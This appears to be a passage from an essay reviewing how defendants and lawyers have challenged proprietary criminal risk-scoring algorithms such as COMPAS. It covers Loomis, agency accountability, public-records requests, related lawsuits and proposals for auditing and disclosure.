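Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" in a practitioners' handbook for a full technical account. They said that explaining how the program transforms its variables was beyond the handbook's scope. They also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges.

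The researchers answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. "Is this truly an informal description?" they wrote. "It is an equation!" They took the reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had guessed. They partly conceded the second objection. When they counted arrests instead of charges, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal record and score, which weakens their earlier finding that COMPAS hardly seemed to depend on criminal history.

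ProPublica's journalists misjudged how COMPAS treats age, and the specialists who corrected them used the wrong measure of criminal history, even though both groups had thousands of scores to study. The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected Loomis to challenge his own score with only a bar chart and 21 answers.

Checking the answers is still worthwhile. Rudin and colleagues count 26 items behind the violence score, besides age and age at first arrest. If each item had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 23 percent of all assessments would contain at least one mistake. But finding a mistake may not be enough to change a decision. A parole board turned down a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez and explained that COMPAS had ranked him "high risk". Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that neither he nor the board knew how the program had arrived at this. He noticed an error on his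 COMPAS form only after the decision. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. He had checked his answers, as the Loomis court said a defendant could, but he needed the calculation to prove that the error mattered.

### Questions for the agency that bought the tool

The people who ran the program could have settled Rodríguez's question by entering the right answer and running the program again. That would have revealed his corrected score without requiring Northpointe to publish its weights. It would not have shown whether the formula was sound.

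Washington makes a broader argument for turning to the agency. She writes that the organisation that bought a risk assessment "is in the best position to justify" how one person's result fits a tool designed for its administrative needs. She wants the debate to extend to procurement, implementation and training. She names those areas, and these questions are illustrations of what a lawyer might ask in each:

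- *Procurement:* What decisions did the department buy COMPAS for, and what does the contract let it disclose?
- *Implementation:* Which COMPAS scale and which comparison group did it use for this defendant, and who checked the entries?
- *Training:* Did anyone teach the staff and the judge that an 8 is a rank and not an 80 percent chance of reoffending?

A defendant in Broward County could have used the question about scales to challenge a COMPAS score. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* reports that officials there used the score meant for parole to decide on pretrial release. The defendant could have argued that this was the wrong score without knowing its weights.

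Asking why an agency bought the tool may also change what the argument is about. Washington's slides contrast "Who was a threat to public safety?" with "Who needs help to succeed?", the question a needs assessment addresses. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017), one of the works in her survey, objects that people on all sides of the debate tend to accept that risk tools exist to predict. If a department bought COMPAS mainly to match people with supervision and treatment, a lawyer can argue that a high score is a reason to offer help and a poor reason for a longer sentence.

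All this assumes that the agency knows the answers and will give them. Ellen Goodman, a law professor who spoke on the same Silicon Flatirons panel, had tested that assumption. Her team sent 43 public-records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, used for pretrial decisions, policing, child welfare and teacher evaluation. She reported these results:

| Response | Requests |
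|---|---|
| Supplied no documents or reported having none | 25 |
| Supplied some documents, typically training slides | 6 |
| Did not reply | 6 |
| Supplied a confidentiality agreement with the vendor | 5 |
| Answered very fully, with everything but the code | 1 |

The municipal court in Mesa, Arizona, told the team that the Arnold Foundation owned the information about its pretrial risk score and referred them there. Other agencies had inadequate records. Goodman also found that the officials who handle records requests don't use the algorithm, and that those who use it don't understand it. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, attribute such ignorance to governments buying these systems with little say in their design and little knowledge of it.

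These findings count against Washington's claim but don't refute it. COMPAS was not among Goodman's six programs, and a records request did produce Wisconsin's draft on comparison groups. Jackson and Mendoza say that every agency using Northpointe's tools "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". Rudin and colleagues reply that "the agency" does not include the person with the score. They are right, but if Northpointe is right about the access, a judge could order the department to explain a score and limit who may see the explanation. The department would also find a court order harder to ignore than a researcher's letter.

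Washington's argument is most convincing on matters an agency decides for itself, such as which scale to use for which decision and how to train its staff. It is weaker on the formula, which many agencies may not understand even if they have it. Goodman proposes that governments refuse to buy a tool unless the vendor supplies continuing documentation, accepts limits on its trade-secret claims and agrees who owns the data and records. Such terms would help people assessed under future contracts, but a defendant scored under an existing contract would still need a judge willing to make the agency answer.

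## How the article was received and how such challenges have fared

Washington wrote for people who argue in court, and some of them noticed her article. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *How to argue with the COMPAS Algorithm*, a two-sentence notice from April 2019, told readers that she had "done the hard work for you". The same month, a law blog reprinted her abstract and called the article "notable". FindLaw's summary, by Vogeler, dealt mostly with her criticism of the *Loomis* decision. None of the three pieces applied her arguments to a case.

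Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, ask what due process requires when a judge uses a risk score, a question close to Washington's subject. They list her article in a footnote with five other works on criminal risk algorithms but don't discuss it. Adler, Picard and Flood (2020), in *Arguing the Algorithm*, advise public defenders on contesting the scores that judges use to decide who stays in jail before trial. They say the defender's role has had little attention and don't cite Washington, whose article had been available for more than a year.

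### Earlier lawsuits over government algorithms

Lawyers were contesting government algorithms in court before Washington's article appeared. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) summarizes a June 2018 workshop where some of them explained how they had done it.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho challenged a secret formula the state used in Medicaid, the public programme that pays for care for poor and disabled people. The AI Now Institute attributes early victories in such cases partly to procedural due process, because states had cut people's benefits without proper notice, an explanation or a chance to object. Plaintiffs also did well with this argument against claims of trade secrecy, because people have a strong case for knowing how the state calculates their benefits. Idaho's plaintiffs later worked with the state's health department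 on a new model.

In a similar case in Arkansas, disclosure of the code and technical documents for a program that allocated home care revealed faults that nobody had noticed before the lawsuit. The program misjudged the needs of people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. Its assessment framework failed to identify those conditions, and its software contained several coding errors.

When a benefits formula reduces someone's hours of care, that person can name it as the cause. Loomis couldn't say the same of his COMPAS score, because the judge had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed it anyway. A benefits formula also affects many people, so one lawsuit can help all of them.

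Houston's school district first used students' test results to award teachers bonuses, then used a similar algorithm to penalize teachers whose students did badly. When members of the teachers' union asked to examine the system, they were told it belonged to a private vendor. The union sued on several grounds and won the right to a trial on its claim that the district had denied teachers meaningful access to a system that affected their jobs.

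The vendor let the union's expert review the program only under tight restrictions, and the expert found it impossible to interpret. This strengthened the teachers' case, since a teacher could hardly contest results that an expert couldn't understand. In Wisconsin, not knowing how the program worked hurt Loomis, because he could not show that his score was wrong. The teachers also had their union's support and were challenging their employer's general policy, whereas Loomis was challenging his own sentence.

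A case from Washington, D.C., is the closest to *Loomis* because it concerned a sentence. A child's lawyers challenged a "Violence Risk Assessment" that the juvenile system had used since 2004. They obtained its questions and the method for administering it, then searched for evidence that it worked. They found only a 20-year-old study and an unpublished master's thesis, and neither showed that it did. The judge applied the Daubert standard, the US Supreme Court's test for expert testimony, and ruled the assessment inadmissible because it had not been adequately validated.

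The lawyers won this argument by asking who had tested the tool, for which they needed no secret formula. Washington wants lawyers to put this kind of question to the agency that bought the tool. Many other tools might have had little independent testing. *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner, Gersen and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 review of 53 validation studies. Nearly every tool had only one or two studies behind it, usually carried out by the group that developed the tool.

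COMPAS is harder to challenge because several states had studied it. The legal setting is also less favourable. In the D.C. case, the assessment was part of an expert's testimony, so the lawyers could invoke the test for expert testimony. Loomis's score was in a presentence report, and Villasenor and Foggo point out that sentencing often lacks the protections that govern evidence at trial.

Even where a good argument exists, nobody may make it for years. The D.C. tool went unchallenged for 14. Defence lawyers at the workshop said most of their colleagues lack the time, energy or expertise for such challenges. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), an interview study of public defenders, found technical, social and institutional barriers to contesting forensic software used to help convict people.

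### Risk scores in the criminal courts

Appeals against risk scores at sentencing have had little success since *Loomis*. In *People v. Younglove* (2019), a Michigan appeals court held that COMPAS did not violate due process, because the score was only a recommendation and the judge could decide how much weight to give it. In 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court vacated two rulings that had found no basis in statute for using risk tools at sentencing. It did not decide the defendants' due process claims, for procedural reasons.

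The Michigan court's reasoning leaves little room for Washington's arguments on appeal. The prosecution can answer that the judge was free to discount the score, no matter how poorly the comparison group fits the defendant. That freedom helps the defendant more at the sentencing hearing, where a lawyer can ask the judge to discount the score.

Brenner and colleagues also describe a racial discrimination claim, which Loomis had not brought. In *Henderson v. Stensberg*, the plaintiff argued that Wisconsin officials supported using COMPAS for parole decisions although they knew it was biased against African Americans, and that they would not pay Northpointe for an upgrade to correct the bias. In March 2020 a federal judge distinguished this claim from Loomis's and denied Northpointe's motion to dismiss, treating it instead as a motion for summary judgment. That motion was still undecided when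 Brenner and colleagues wrote.

Canada's Supreme Court was more receptive than Wisconsin's to an argument close to Washington's on comparison groups. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), it sided with a Métis man who objected that nobody had adequately validated a risk tool on Indigenous people. The tool could have overestimated or underestimated his risk. Similarly, nobody had completed a study of COMPAS on Wisconsin's own population. The Wisconsin court knew this but only warned judges about it.

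Adler and colleagues report a successful challenge in New Jersey, where judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial. A visiting judge detained a man because of his high score, although his lawyers had argued that he had a job and had never faced a felony charge. They appealed, and the higher court reversed the decision and sent the case to a different judge. The account comes from the public defender's office that won the appeal. The PSA's scoring system is public, which makes this kind of argument stronger than it would be with COMPAS. A lawyer can show the judge that the score leaves out the client's job, so the judge need not worry about counting it twice.

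Adler and colleagues also recommend telling judges what happened to other people with the same rating. In the data behind the PSA, 8 percent of the people it flagged as at risk of violence before trial were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 2 percent of those it didn't flag. Flagged people were therefore about four times as likely to be arrested for one, but a judge who saw the word "violence" would probably guess a risk much higher than 8 percent.

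Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looked for a wider pattern in 168 legal challenges to algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries. They cover employment, credit, housing, healthcare, benefits, online platforms and criminal justice. Stewart sorted them by how much evidence the challengers could get about the system:

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
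|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access were suits against online platforms, which US law shields from liability. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the difference in the rest of the table, where access appears to nearly guarantee success. People with weak cases often never sue, and the 9 percent is based on only 11 resolved cases.

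The coding may also exaggerate the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Some cases may therefore have been coded as having access because the lawyers argued them well. Stewart coded every case alone. He also counted a settlement of at least $50,000 or a regulator's finding as a success, though a defendant at sentencing is seeking neither.

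### Audits, disclosure and legislation

Washington's approach depends on a lawyer knowing what to ask. Villasenor and Foggo propose three duties that would apply in every case:

- *Auditability:* someone must preserve a snapshot of the algorithm, and of the data it considered, each time it produces a risk assessment.
- *Transparency:* the company may not use trade-secret law to keep this information from the court or the defendant, though a judge can issue a protective order to stop it spreading further.
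- *Consistency:* the tool must not give materially different results at different times to people with nearly identical profiles.

They designed these duties for tools that keep learning from new data, though they had not seen such tools in widespread use in criminal risk assessment. The duties would still be useful with COMPAS. If Wisconsin replaced its comparison group, as its draft recommended, two people who gave identical answers a year apart could get different scores. Neither could find out why unless the state had recorded which comparison group it used for each of them.

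*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) faults the *Loomis* court for placing an enormous burden of proof on the defendant. It proposes shifting the burden towards whoever relies on the prediction and requiring the decision to account for the prediction's uncertainty. Under this approach, the state might have had to establish which population the program had compared Loomis with.

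Stewart proposes a right to experiment. A person could change an input, have the program run again and see whether the result changed, while the company kept the formula secret. Stewart is mainly concerned with jobs, credit, housing and online platforms, but such a right would also have helped Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the error on his COMPAS form.

Legislators could impose any of these duties, but several states have instead passed laws requiring risk assessments. Brenner and colleagues report that by 2020, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a defendant's risk and needs assessment, and Oklahoma required an assessment before sentencing. A lawyer in Kentucky can still dispute what a score means but can't easily ask the judge to ignore it.

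Public defenders have also tried to influence legislation. Adler and colleagues describe how defence organisations in New York joined a successful campaign against a proposal to let judges consider dangerousness when setting bail. The proposal would have expanded the use of risk algorithms. In New Jersey, defenders lobbied to limit the charges for which the law presumes that a person should stay in jail before trial. A high score makes that presumption harder to overcome, so limiting those charges reduced the harm a score could do.

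In 2020, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Bansak and Paulson report in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024) that opponents spent about $10 million on a campaign portraying the algorithms as discriminatory.

Their own experiment suggests that voters might not support making ProPublica's test law. They asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, that differed in their error rates. In the version about pretrial release, closing a 20-point gap between the false positive rates of white and minority defendants mattered about as much to respondents as cutting both rates by three points. Respondents gave more weight to mistakes about minority defendants than about white ones, but they cared most about crimes by people the decision-maker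 had wrongly released.

### Faults beyond the algorithm

In *Opening the Black Box*, a 2025 essay on race and algorithms in criminal law, Eaglin warns against focusing on one technology at a time. She argues that scholars who debate whether to fix or abolish an algorithm can overlook the laws and social assumptions that sustain racial inequality. Participants in the AI Now Institute's workshop also worried about "tinkering with the algorithmic systems at the margins" while agencies remained underfunded and the police concentrated on poor communities.

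Eaglin discusses Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer killed Michael Brown in 2014. The US Justice Department found that the town's court used arrest warrants almost exclusively to make people pay what they owed. African Americans accounted for 96 percent of known arrests solely for an outstanding municipal warrant. A risk tool that counts previous arrests could give these people higher scores, and their lawyers could check every answer and learn every weight without finding a mistake.

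Throwing out the score would not solve this, because the judge would still see the arrests. Judges may also add their own biases. Brenner and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants saw the race and risk score of invented defendants. The participants tended to rate Black defendants as riskier than the scores predicted, and white defendants as less risky.

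Washington was aware of the wider problem, and her abstract ends by suggesting that defendants may be losing procedural due process in exchange for automating an overloaded system. Her arguments can't change how a town polices its residents, but a lawyer can raise that policing when disputing a score. Adler and colleagues advise defenders to remind judges of biased policing whenever the court considers the risk of another arrest.
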